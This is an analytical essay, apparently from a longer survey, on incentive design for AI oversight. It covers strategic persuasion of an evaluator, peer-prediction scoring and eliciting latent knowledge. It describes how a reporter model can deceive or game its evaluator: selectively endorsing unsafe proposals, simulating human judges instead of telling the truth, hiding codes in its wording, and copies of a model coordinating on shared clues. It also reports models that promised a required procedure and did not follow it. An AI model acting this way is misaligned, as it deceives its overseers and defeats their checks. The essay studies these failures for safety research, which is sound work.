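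To show that no third policy does better, we have to include the payment in the graph of the reporter's payoff. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) proved that the same geometric method works when a policy has a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes, and a payment per bit is such a cost with the sign reversed. Write μ for the evaluator's belief that the proposal is safe and H(μ) for the entropy of that belief. Apart from a constant, the reporter's payoff is −wH(μ) when μ is below one half, and b − wH(μ) when it is one half or more. Full disclosure moves every belief to 0 or 1, so it is optimal exactly when the graph never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has height bμ at μ.

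Below one half the graph always stays under the line. From one half up, it does so when

b(1 − μ) ≤ wH(μ).

At μ = 1/2 this becomes b/2 ≤ w. Beliefs above 1/2 add no further requirement, because the entropy curve lies above the straight line from one bit at μ = 1/2 to zero at μ = 1. Full disclosure is therefore optimal exactly when w is at least b/2, whatever share of the proposals is safe.

A payment below this threshold does not make the reports more honest. Both pieces of the graph curve upward, so the only beliefs worth producing are 0, 1/2 and 1. As long as w is less than b/2, the reporter still does best by endorsing 3/7 of the unsafe proposals. An evaluator who slightly underestimates what an approval is worth to the reporter therefore gets the same reports as one who pays nothing.

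At the threshold, an honest reporter collects 0.881 × b/2, or about 0.44b per proposal, for its information, which is more than the 0.3b it gives up. The evaluator can recover the difference by charging a flat fee, since the fee doesn't change which policy is best. In training, where the payment is a reward signal, only the ratio of w to b matters.

Paying for TVD information also works, but the required payment is different. The honest policy has a TVD information of 0.42 with the true state and the persuasive policy has 0.24, so the payment per unit must reach 0.3b/0.18, or about 1.67b. If the share of safe proposals, p, is below one half, the general formula is b/(2p). The required payment per unit therefore rises as safe proposals become rarer, whereas the required payment per bit does not change.

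All these payments are for information about the true state, which the evaluator in the cases that motivate peer prediction never observes. It can pay only for information about a peer's report. A peer's errors blur the difference between an honest and a persuasive report, and so raise the price of honesty:

| What the evaluator pays for information about | Lowest payment per bit that makes full disclosure optimal |
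|---|---|
| The true state | 0.50b |
| An honest peer that misjudges a random 10% of proposals | 0.94b |
| A peer that independently endorses 3/7 of the unsafe proposals | 1.35b |
| A peer that endorses everything | No payment is enough |

With the peer in the second row, for example, an honest report shares 0.456 bits and a persuasive one shares 0.137. Persuasion loses the reporter only 0.319 bits instead of 0.6, so each bit has to be worth almost twice as much. The later rows matter because peers may also want approvals, especially if they are copies of the same model. To set w correctly, the evaluator would have to know how much the reporter values an approval, how accurate the peer is, and what policy the peer follows.

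Occasional checks would avoid most of this. If the evaluator can establish the truth about a random tenth of the proposals, it can create the same incentive by making the reward for information about those ten times as large, as long as the reporter can't influence which ones it checks. This doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody can establish.

### When more bits don't improve decisions

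The persuasive report conveys 0.281 bits but does not improve the evaluator's decision. In the photograph example, almost the same amount, 0.278 bits, let somebody guess a viewer's answer correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%. The two differ because a report improves a decision only if it sometimes changes what the evaluator does and makes the result better.

The statistician David Blackwell showed that report A is at least as useful as report B to every decision-maker, whatever their priors and stakes, exactly when B is a garbling of A. In that case, by the data processing inequality, A also conveys at least as many bits as B. But A can convey more bits than B even when B is not a garbling of A, and then some decision-makers will prefer B.

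An error-prone but impartial reporter that endorses 80% of the safe proposals and 20% of the unsafe ones conveys 0.236 bits, less than the persuasive reporter's 0.281. Of the proposals it endorses, 63% are safe, compared with about 10% of the rest, so an evaluator who follows its advice is right in 80% of cases instead of 70%.

The persuasive reporter would be the better choice for an evaluator who has to decide which proposals to discard for good, and who discards one only if it is at least 95% certain to be unsafe. The persuasive reporter identifies 40% of the proposals as certainly unsafe, so the evaluator can discard those, whereas the clumsy reporter never leaves the evaluator certain enough to discard any.

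Shannon information is in effect an average of a report's usefulness over all approval thresholds, with the most weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. The persuasive report is useful at thresholds below 50% and useless at thresholds of 50% or higher, including the evaluator's. A reporter can therefore keep part of its score by supplying information that won't change the decision it cares about. To do this, it has to know roughly where the evaluator's threshold is.

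### Can a reporter commit itself?

The persuasive policy works only if the reporter can commit to it, which a reporter may not be able to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume commitment, meaning that the reporter fixes its policy in advance, the evaluator knows the policy, and the reporter sticks to it after seeing each case. They defend this assumption for settings such as clinical trials, where researchers register the design before collecting data, and schools that adopt a coarse grading system.

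Without commitment, the reporter endorses all 70 unsafe proposals, because once it sees a proposal, endorsing it leads to approval and refusing doesn't. Endorsements then carry no information, so the evaluator goes back to rejecting everything, and the reporter's approvals fall from 60% to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the payoff with commitment is the most a reporter can get from any form of communication with a rational evaluator.

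Economists call communication without commitment, cost or proof "cheap talk". It can still convey information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the reporter then reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem. Suppose that a proposal's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, and that the reporter wants the evaluator's estimate to be 0.1 too high. They can then sustain at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which the evaluator responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. At a true quality of 0.3, the reporter would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If it wanted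 the estimate to be 0.25 too high, no information would get through.

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied reporters that want the same thing whatever the truth is, like the one that wants approvals. Without commitment, the best payoff is given by the smallest quasiconcave function at or above the graph, where a quasiconcave function is one that never falls and then rises again. The step in the approval example is already quasiconcave, so the reporter gets the step's height at 30%, which is zero.

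In other cases such a reporter can gain credibility by making its favourite message less reliable. Imagine that exactly one of two proposals, A and B, is safe, with equal chances, and that the evaluator funds a proposal only if it is at least 60% likely to be the safe one. The reporter earns 2 if A is funded and 1 if B is. If the evaluator believed every recommendation, the reporter would always recommend A. Suppose instead that the reporter recommends A whenever A is safe and also in two thirds of the cases where B is safe. When it recommends A, A is then safe exactly 60% of the time, so the evaluator is indifferent between funding it and not, and may fund it only half the time. Both recommendations now earn the reporter 1 on average, so it has no reason to abandon the policy. If it could commit to a policy in advance, it could earn 1.83 on average, and without any communication it would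 earn nothing.

According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), for almost all preferences the reporter gains from commitment exactly when its best policy involves randomness. The policy of endorsing 3/7 of the unsafe proposals involves randomness because chance alone determines which ones the reporter endorses.

Training fixes a model's weights before it sees any particular proposal, but that alone does not give it the commitment it needs. The evaluator also has to know the policy, and training has to reward the policy as a whole. If the evaluator approves whatever the model endorses, every endorsement of an unsafe proposal earns a reward, and training pushes the rate at which the model endorses unsafe proposals past 3/7 towards 1. The persuasive policy is best only if the evaluator tracks how endorsed proposals turn out and stops approving them once more than half prove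 unsafe.

To build that kind of record, somebody must eventually discover the truth. If nobody does, a cautious evaluator will ignore the model, and a trusting one may do much worse than the theory of persuasion predicts. If the model endorses everything and the evaluator believes it, 70% of the decisions are wrong. The 60% limit on approvals applies only when the evaluator has accurate expectations about the model.

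Partial commitment can be nearly as valuable to the reporter as full commitment, until it becomes too weak. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers a sender that commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. It shows that a small increase in this probability can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff, and that the receiver can benefit from weaker commitment. The approval example has such a drop. Suppose the reporter usually follows its announced policy but can sometimes replace the report with any message, and always endorses when it can. If this happens in at most 3/7 of cases, the reporter can compensate with a stricter announced policy and still get 60% approvals. Above 3/7, endorsed proposals are mostly unsafe under any announced policy, and approvals fall to zero.

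### What the evaluator can secure

An evaluator can always ignore a report, so a reporter whose policy it knows cannot make its decisions worse on average than they would be without one. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how far above this floor the evaluator can get when the reporter persuades as well as it can. In their model the state is a string of n yes/no facts. The evaluator earns a point for each fact it guesses correctly, and the reporter earns a point for each guess of "yes", true or not. Let R₀ be the evaluator's expected score with no report. With an honest report it would be n. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any policy that is optimal for the reporter, the evaluator's score is at most

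(n + R₀)/2.

A persuasive reporter therefore provides at most half the improvement an honest one would. Since the evaluator can guess at least half of the facts correctly without help, its score can't exceed 1.5 times R₀.

The proof relies on a trade-off between the two sides' scores. When the truth is "yes", a correct guess earns both sides a point, but when it is "no", only one of them can score, so the more the reporter can secure, the less is left for the evaluator. Yachbes and Tardos give a simple policy that secures the reporter a substantial score. The reporter draws a second, imaginary state at random and tells the evaluator that the truth is one of the two, without revealing which. Wherever the two states differ, the evaluator is indifferent and can guess "yes". The optimal policy earns the reporter at least as much as this one, which puts an upper bound on the evaluator's score.

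When the facts are independent, the evaluator gains nothing from the reporter. For ten unrelated proposals, each with a 30% chance of being safe, it makes seven correct decisions on average with or without the reporter. Correlations help the evaluator because one message then affects its beliefs about several facts, and the reporter can't always bring each belief to the level it wants. In the best case that Yachbes and Tardos found, which has six correlated facts, the evaluator's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9. An honest reporter would have raised it to 6. Although the paper's title refers to guarantees, these results are upper limits on the benefit from a misaligned reporter, and the evaluator is guaranteed only a score of at least R₀.

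The evaluator may do better by committing to a rule for responding to reports. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, looks for the rule with the best outcome in the worst equilibrium, and finds that complete commitment guarantees nothing. A reporter that always wants the same thing will tell the truth under a fixed rule only if the rule rewards every message equally, in which case the reporter may as well choose its messages at random.

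Iakovlev's solution is to follow the rule most of the time and leave the remaining cases to a human who interprets the message freely. For example, a reporter might want the largest possible budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a proposal that is either strong or weak. In half of the cases, an automatic rule pays 1 for the message "strong" and 0 for "weak". In the other half, a human pays what the proposal seems to deserve. The reporter will use both messages only if they earn the same on average, so the human has to pay 1 more for "weak" than for "strong". The human does this only if they are certain that "weak" means strong and "strong" means weak. The reporter thus fully reveals the proposal's quality, but with the labels swapped.

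When the reporter has only two possible signals, this approach can guarantee the same payoff as the best equilibrium under full commitment. With more signals, the best guarantee comes from a single yes/no question and is smaller. In Iakovlev's example of an insurer and an applicant with three possible risk levels, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without communication, 0.23 with the guarantee and 0.27 in the best equilibrium under full commitment.

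The guarantee also assumes that the reporter doesn't send the same message every time. Iakovlev excludes equilibria in which it does, and acknowledges that none of these mechanisms can eliminate them. This exclusion matters for AI oversight because training could realistically produce a model that calls every proposal strong.

If the evaluator knows roughly how likely the reporter is to be honest, it can use that instead. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser that tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The evaluator gets the best worst-case result by accepting advice at face value when the resulting belief falls inside a "trust region", and otherwise acting as if the belief were on the region's edge, which limits the influence of extreme claims. In the approval example, an evaluator with no other evidence gains from the adviser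 only if the adviser is honest more than 70% of the time, because the evaluator is already right that often without advice.

### Persuasion by language models

Language models can learn to persuade, though the experiments that show this don't reproduce the conditions of the theory. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds a test from four collections of human debates and arguments. One model, the sender, is rewarded according to how close it brings another model, the receiver, to a given position on a disputed claim. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger gains. Reinforcement learning made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, comparable to much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

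The training rewarded each message separately, and the receiver stayed fixed and did not see the sender's policy. The sender was therefore not committed to a policy, and the receiver could not work out how informative a favourable message was. This makes the experiment closer to the case of a trusting evaluator than to Bayesian persuasion. The harm done by the persuasion is also hard to measure, because disputed opinions have no agreed answers against which to count the receiver's mistakes.

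He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to supply the missing commitment in words. Their persuader announces how honest it is, for instance by telling a car buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying and a 20% chance that the seller is honest. It then describes the car and walks the buyer through the calculation. The persuader chooses the percentages so that acceptance is just worthwhile, as in the approval example. He and colleagues measured how often other models accepted the offer when the persuader knew the relevant probabilities and payoffs:

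| Persuader | Announces its honesty and calculates | Simple appeal | Appeal with rhetorical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3 0.6B after fine-tuning | 95% | 58% | 59% |

The advantage was smaller when the models had to infer the probabilities and payoffs from a description. In that setting, GPT-5 succeeded 96% of the time with an everyday-language version of the method and 83% of the time with the simple appeal.

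The persuader doesn't have to keep to the honesty rate it announces. It could declare that it endorses 3/7 of unsafe proposals and then endorse all of them, and an evaluator that believed the declaration would approve everything. The high success rates therefore suggest a weakness in the models being persuaded, which often treated an unverifiable promise as a commitment.

### What text can reveal about behaviour

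The data processing inequality also applies to the evaluator, whose judgement is a processed version of the report. If a reporter endorses a set of proposals in identical words, and half are safe and half unsafe, the evaluator cannot tell them apart by reading the endorsements more carefully. Shin (2026) uses this idea in *The Compliance Gap* to argue that an evaluator who reads only what a model writes cannot detect whether the model followed instructions about how to do a task.

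Shin instructed six models from 2024 and 2025 to check 50 files by opening each one individually. In all 60 sessions with the default wording, the models processed the files in a batch instead. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten sessions but never did. When Shin removed the tools for batch processing, the average compliance rate rose to 75%.

The theoretical claim is much stronger than these results. Let T be the text, B the model's behaviour, and D the residual, which is the difference between B and its expected value given T. Shin's theorem is that any rating f(T) based on the text alone has zero mutual information with D, and Shin concludes that no human or AI reader, "present or future", can detect the gap.

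The inequality supports only the first step of the proof, I(D;f(T)) ≤ I(D;T). The rating can't carry more information about D than the text does, but the text may still carry some. To get I(D;T) = 0, Shin also assumes that the residual is independent of the text. The residual averages zero for every text by construction, but independence is a much stronger requirement.

If the model either complies or doesn't, the assumption can hold in only two ways. One is that the probability of compliance is the same for every text. The text is then useless for detection, but the proof has assumed its own conclusion. The other is that every text shows with certainty whether the model complied, so the residual is always zero. The theorem's equation still holds in that case, even though any competent reader could detect compliance.

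The final step, a minimum error rate, has a separate problem with yes/no outcomes. Shin derives it from Fano's inequality, which turns remaining uncertainty into a lower bound on the error rate. That bound is positive only if more than one bit of uncertainty remains, and a yes/no outcome has at most one bit.

The inequality does limit what any reader of the text can learn about the behaviour to I(B;T). That quantity has to be measured by experiment, and Shin's evidence on it is mixed. Nine people without special expertise read the text from 29 sessions, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Guessing among the three available answers would probably have found some, so the raters seem to have systematically favoured the other answers. In a preliminary test on the same sessions, six language models averaged 40–53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.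 If that result holds up, the text contains some information about the behaviour, contrary to the assumption in the proof.

When training rewards only the text, there is still good reason to expect the text to carry little information. A model that claims to have read every file earns the same reward whether or not it did, so training does nothing to keep the two cases distinguishable. Shin's recommendation to inspect the log of the model's tool calls does not depend on the theorem. Because the software that executes the calls writes the log, the log gives an evaluator evidence that does not depend on what the model chooses to disclose. Automatic scoring of the logs matched a human reference at least 95% of the time.

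## What if one reporter knows more than it is asked to report?

A reporter that cares only about its score can gain by misreporting if it has side information. The proof in the first section covers only reports made from the signal alone, so it doesn't apply to a reporter with side information, even when all its peers are honest.

### A clue that predicts the peer

In the photograph example, the evaluator asks each viewer for a personal impression, and the reporter's impression matches the peer's answer 80% of the time. Suppose the reporter has also seen how a website's moderators tagged each photograph, and the tag matches the peer's answer 90% of the time. The peer has not seen the tags and answers honestly. A reporter that copies the tag scores 0.40 in TVD information (0.90 − 0.50), while one that honestly reports its impression scores 0.30.

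With a clue Z, the report depends on the signal and the clue together. The chain Y → X → R from the original proof becomes Y → (X,Z) → R, and the inequality gives

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X).

The last term is the information that the clue adds about the peer's answer once the signal is known. The clue can raise the score by at most this amount, which is zero if the clue is a private coin toss.

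If the impression and the tag miss the peer's answer independently of each other, the reporter faces four cases:

| Own impression | Tag | Share of photographs | Chance that the peer says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 37% | 97% |
| Yes | No | 13% | 31% |
| No | Yes | 13% | 69% |
| No | No | 37% | 3% |

When the tag and the reporter's impression conflict, the peer is more likely to agree with the tag. The reporter's best yes/no report therefore follows the tag and ignores the impression, so on 26% of the photographs it says the opposite of what it saw. Honesty is no longer the best reply even to honest peers, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium.

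A single clue that is less reliable than the signal would not change a yes/no answer here, but several together can. If two independent clues each match the peer 70% of the time and both contradict the signal, the odds are 5.4 to 1 in their favour, which outweighs the signal's 4 to 1. A language model that has read many answers by similar models may have many such clues about what a peer will say.

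### Does honesty mean reporting everything?

One defence of the guarantee is that the example describes the signal too narrowly. Kong and Schoenebeck define private information as whatever the reporter receives, and honesty as passing it on unchanged. By that definition the viewer's signal is the impression and the tag together, and a report of the tag alone is a garbling. The inequality then applies again, with these results:

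| What the reporter states | TVD information | Shannon information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Its impression | 0.30 | 0.278 |
| The tag | 0.40 | 0.531 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.636 |

No report scores higher than full disclosure, so the defence is mathematically correct. In practice it works best for open text, where a viewer can write that the picture looks harmless but that the moderators tagged it as violent. Leaving out the impression lowers this viewer's score by 0.105 bits under Shannon information but not at all under TVD information, as with the merged "certain" and "leaning" answers in the first section.

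A yes/no answer can't convey both items, so the reporter has to group four cases into two answers. It scores highest with the grouping that best predicts the peer, regardless of what it was asked.

The defence also fails when the evaluator wants only the reporter's own view. A hospital that orders a second reading of a scan already has the first, and it learns nothing from a radiologist who repeats it. A different payment formula would not help. The reporter's expected payment for an answer is the average of what it earns if the peer says yes and if the peer says no, weighted by the chance of each. The advantage of saying yes over saying no is therefore a straight-line function of the chance that the peer says yes. To make viewers report their impressions, this advantage would have to be negative at 3%, positive at 31%, negative at 69% and positive at 97%, but a straight line can change sign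 only once.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, prove the general rule that payments can make honesty strictly best only if beliefs about the peers that call for different truthful answers lie in separate convex regions. Their result covers payment schemes that score the answers to different questions separately, as every strictly truthful scheme they know of does.

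Asking for both items solves the problem in this example, because each of the four cases implies a different forecast of the peer's answer, and a proper scoring rule can reward each forecast. But if the tag were only as reliable as the impression, the peer would be equally likely to say yes or no whenever the two conflicted, regardless of which one was yes. Zheng and colleagues show that payments of this kind cannot distinguish between two truthful answers if the reporter would hold the same belief about its peers in both cases. The reporter could therefore swap its impression and the tag in its report without lowering its expected payment.

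They also find cases in which an evaluator has to ask for more information than it wants. Suppose a restaurant may be bad, average or good, and two diners' errors are independent given its true quality. An evaluator who is unsure how accurate the diners are might want only the expected number of stars. No payment of this kind makes honest reports of that number strictly best. The evaluator has to ask for the probability of each quality level and work out the expected number itself.

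### When impressions are finer than the permitted answers

A reporter can have side information without any outside source. A teaching assistant who must mark an essay "high" or "low" also knows whether it was a clear case or a close one. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study how this extra detail affects several well-known payment schemes.

In their main example, each grader's impression is a number, the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's own error. Quality and error each follow a standard bell curve centred on zero. The evaluator announces a threshold, and a grader following the threshold strategy says "high" for every impression above the threshold and "low" for the rest. The strategy is an equilibrium if no grader gains by departing from it while the others follow it.

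Under the simple payment for agreement with a threshold of 0.1, a grader who knew only that an essay was above the threshold would expect the peer to agree 64% of the time, so the standard analysis finds no problem. But a grader whose impression is 0.11 knows more than that. Part of any above-average impression is probably error, so this grader expects the peer's impression to be closer to the average and puts the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at only 48%. The grader therefore expects a higher payment for saying "low". Once graders just above the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises and gives the next group the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low" for every essay. Only a threshold of exactly zero avoids this drift, and even then any small disturbance sets it off.

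Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts chance agreement, prevents this collapse, but the evaluator can no longer choose the threshold. Suppose a strict teacher sets the threshold at 1, so that 76% of essays should get "low". A grader whose impression is exactly 1 believes the peer has a 66% chance of saying "low". Saying "low" then earns 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10 on average, and saying "high" earns 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10. Graders whose impressions are slightly below 1 also expect to earn more by saying "high". The best reply to peers who use a threshold of 1 is a threshold of about 0.27.

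As graders adjust, the threshold falls to zero, where half the essays get each mark. Frongillo and colleagues show that this is the only stable threshold in the bell-curve model, whatever the teacher announces. They find the same for Kong's determinant payment, which Chen and colleagues used to train language models to mark answers, and for a scheme that also asks each grader to forecast the others' reports. The payment still gets information from the graders, but it also determines which essays count as "high".

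The result depends on how impressions are distributed. If the distribution is lopsided, the stable threshold moves towards the longer tail. If the essays fall into three well-separated groups, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment has two stable thresholds, one in each gap, and the teacher can choose between them. With two such groups, even the simple payment for agreement has a stable threshold in the gap. Marking clear-cut answers as right or wrong may therefore be less affected than grading essays on a continuous scale. But an evaluator who cannot see the impressions has trouble telling which case applies.

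Frongillo and colleagues propose fixing this by asking for finer answers and merging them afterwards. Graders choose among four marks, and the payment counts neighbouring marks as agreement. In simulations of the bell-curve model, the graders settle on thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then treat only the top mark as "high", or the top two, or the top three, which passes about 30%, 50% or 70% of the essays. Merging the marks doesn't change the graders' incentives, because the payment depends on the original marks. This is more robust than a two-answer scheme, but the teacher still can't pass exactly the top 10%. More marks give the teacher more thresholds to choose from, but the graders' behaviour still determines where those thresholds lie.

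### Reporting what a human would conclude

For AI oversight, the most important clue may be knowledge of how people judge answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering internally, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

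The developers therefore train a reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using the model's internal state. They can label only cases that people understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the model's internal representation into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
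- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

The two kinds of reporter give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. Developers therefore can't tell which kind they have by comparing its answers with human labels in such cases, however many they collect. The answers differ only when people would be fooled, which is when developers most need the truth.

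Errors in the labels make the problem worse. If people predictably mislabel 2% of a balanced set of cases, the translator agrees with the labels 98% of the time and the simulator agrees 100% of the time. The translator's TVD information is then 0.48, and the simulator's is 0.50. Like the viewer who copied the tag, the simulator gains by reporting whatever best predicts the answer it will be compared with.

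Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most likely one according to the model's own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally on the training objective under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an honest model isn't guaranteed, but not how likely a dishonest one is, and it assumes that training doesn't favour some models over others that perform equally well. The theorem might not apply to a method that inspects a model's internal workings or favours translation for some other reason.

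Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person plan the tampering and then label the result, which would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks every trick a person could think of would still pass. If AI assistants teach the labellers more, the reporter can simulate the better-informed labellers. Each improvement reduces the number of cases in which the simulator is wrong, but leaves errors about facts that the model has learned and that even the assisted humans don't understand.

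Robertson and Koyejo present their information score as a way to approach the same problem without access to a model's internals. The score replaces the human label with a peer's answer, so the reporter has reason to simulate the peer instead of the human. Predicting the peer's answer leads to the truth if the peer is honest and knows as much as the reporter. But if the peer is a weaker model with predictable blind spots, the reporter can score higher by reproducing them than by reporting what it knows.

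Another idea is to reward answers for the information they carry about the model's internal state. Two situations can produce identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Only the translator answers differently in the two situations, so its answers carry more information than the simulator's. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how a dishonest reporter could match the translator's information by using details of the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it.

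Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI model with a task. A reporter could pass that test by hiding a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. As with swapped labels, a person without the key would not get the information. The Alignment Research Center thinks a simple code is almost always available. Stricter versions of the proposal, which limit wording and require consistent answers, fail only under more pessimistic assumptions.

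In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use the model's knowledge of its evaluator. They tell the model how reliable the evaluator is during training, then tell it after training that the evaluator is strict. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible an evaluator the prompt described. When the prompt described a strict evaluator, the trained model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Mismatched descriptions gave no improvement, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree.

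The task was also much easier than the diamond problem. Across half the range of rewards, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it, so the model had seen honesty rewarded under some descriptions and only had to extend that pattern. Harris and colleagues could describe the evaluator's weakness exactly because they had designed it. The vault's developers could tell their model that the evaluator knows everything, but they have no labelled examples of what such an evaluator would say when the video fools everyone.

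## What if several reporters share the same extra information?

A clue that just one reporter has is useful only if it helps predict what honest peers will say. If several reporters have the same clue, they can all base their answers on it and will then agree with one another, even if the clue has nothing to do with the question.

### Why a worthless clue can pay more than honesty

Suppose each photograph in the earlier example has a file number, and two reporters say yes whenever the number is even. They always agree, and each says yes half the time, so their TVD information is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for two honest viewers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives the same result. It removes agreement that comes from always giving the same answer, but these answers vary from one photograph to the next.

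*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem with the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and grammar. Length and grammar are side information that several reporters can obtain with little effort and on which they can agree.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule out such agreement if it bases payments only on the reports and starts without knowing the signals' distribution. If the careful judgement and the cheap signal follow the same distribution, the evaluator can't tell which one it is receiving. It then has to pay the same for both, and reporters who use the cheap signal save effort. The theorem shows only that every such scheme fails in some situations. In others, careful judgements agree closely enough to earn more than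 any cheap signal, but the evaluator can't tell from the reports which situation it is in.

A suitable clue is almost always available. Gao and colleagues point out that anyone who can read an item's description can run it through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is the same for everyone who computes it.

How much a reporter earns by using a clue depends on how many others use it. A reporter earns nothing if it follows file numbers while its peers are honest, or if it is honest while its peers follow file numbers. All reporters being honest is therefore an equilibrium, and so is all of them following file numbers. If a share s of the possible peers follow file numbers, an honest reporter earns 0.30(1 − s) on average and one that follows file numbers earns 0.50s. A reporter earns more by switching to file numbers once more than three eighths of its possible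 peers follow them.

### Coordination without communication

Copies of one model can follow a rule together without first agreeing on it, as people would have to, because a change in the model's weights changes every copy at once. If a model plays both reporter and peer in training, and an update makes it follow file numbers on one recognisable tenth of the photographs, both copies switch on the same photographs. Neither has to risk switching alone, and the average score rises immediately from 0.30 to 0.32.

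Different models can also share a clue without agreeing to, because similar training can give them the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

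Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, so shared training may not explain the whole excess. But models from the same company or with the same architecture made more of the same mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is about

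n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so these three count as only 1.41. Using several companies' models made little difference. Errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Correlations on other tasks fall in the same range. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in small models' rough estimates of quantities had a correlation of 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. For models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The comparison with humans is rough because all forecasters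 of an event share the error due to chance, and the human figures come from other questions. Still, these results make it hard to accept Chen and colleagues' assumption that models run separately make independent errors.

When reporters share errors, becoming more accurate can lower a reporter's score. Suppose a reporter and its peer each answer 92% of a balanced set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree 85.3% of the time and score 0.353 in TVD information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree 93.5% of the time and score 0.435, although neither is more accurate. If the reporter then learns to answer every question correctly, it agrees with its peer only 92% of the time, and its score falls to 0.420. With independent errors, the same improvement would have raised its score by 0.067. Training on this score can therefore push a model to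 keep the mistakes it shares with its peers, even if it doesn't know that the peers exist.

### Paying only for what the clue can't explain

An evaluator that knows the clue can remove its effect by conditioning, which means scoring only the dependence between reports that remains when a known variable is held fixed. In the example, the evaluator sorts the photographs by whether their file numbers are even or odd and calculates the information within each group. Reporters that follow file numbers give the same answer for every photograph in a group, so they earn zero. Honest viewers still earn 0.30, because file numbers have nothing to do with violence.

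The repair works less well if the evaluator has only an imperfect copy of the clue. Suppose the copy is right 90% of the time. Among the photographs it marks as even, both reporters say yes to 90% and no to 10%. If they answered independently at those rates, they would both say yes 81% of the time, so each of the four gaps is 0.09 and the TVD information is 0.18. In general, if the copy is right with probability q, the remaining TVD information is 2q(1 − q).

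| How often the evaluator's copy is right | TVD information left | Shannon information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no use) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reports, whatever the copy | 0.30 | 0.28 |

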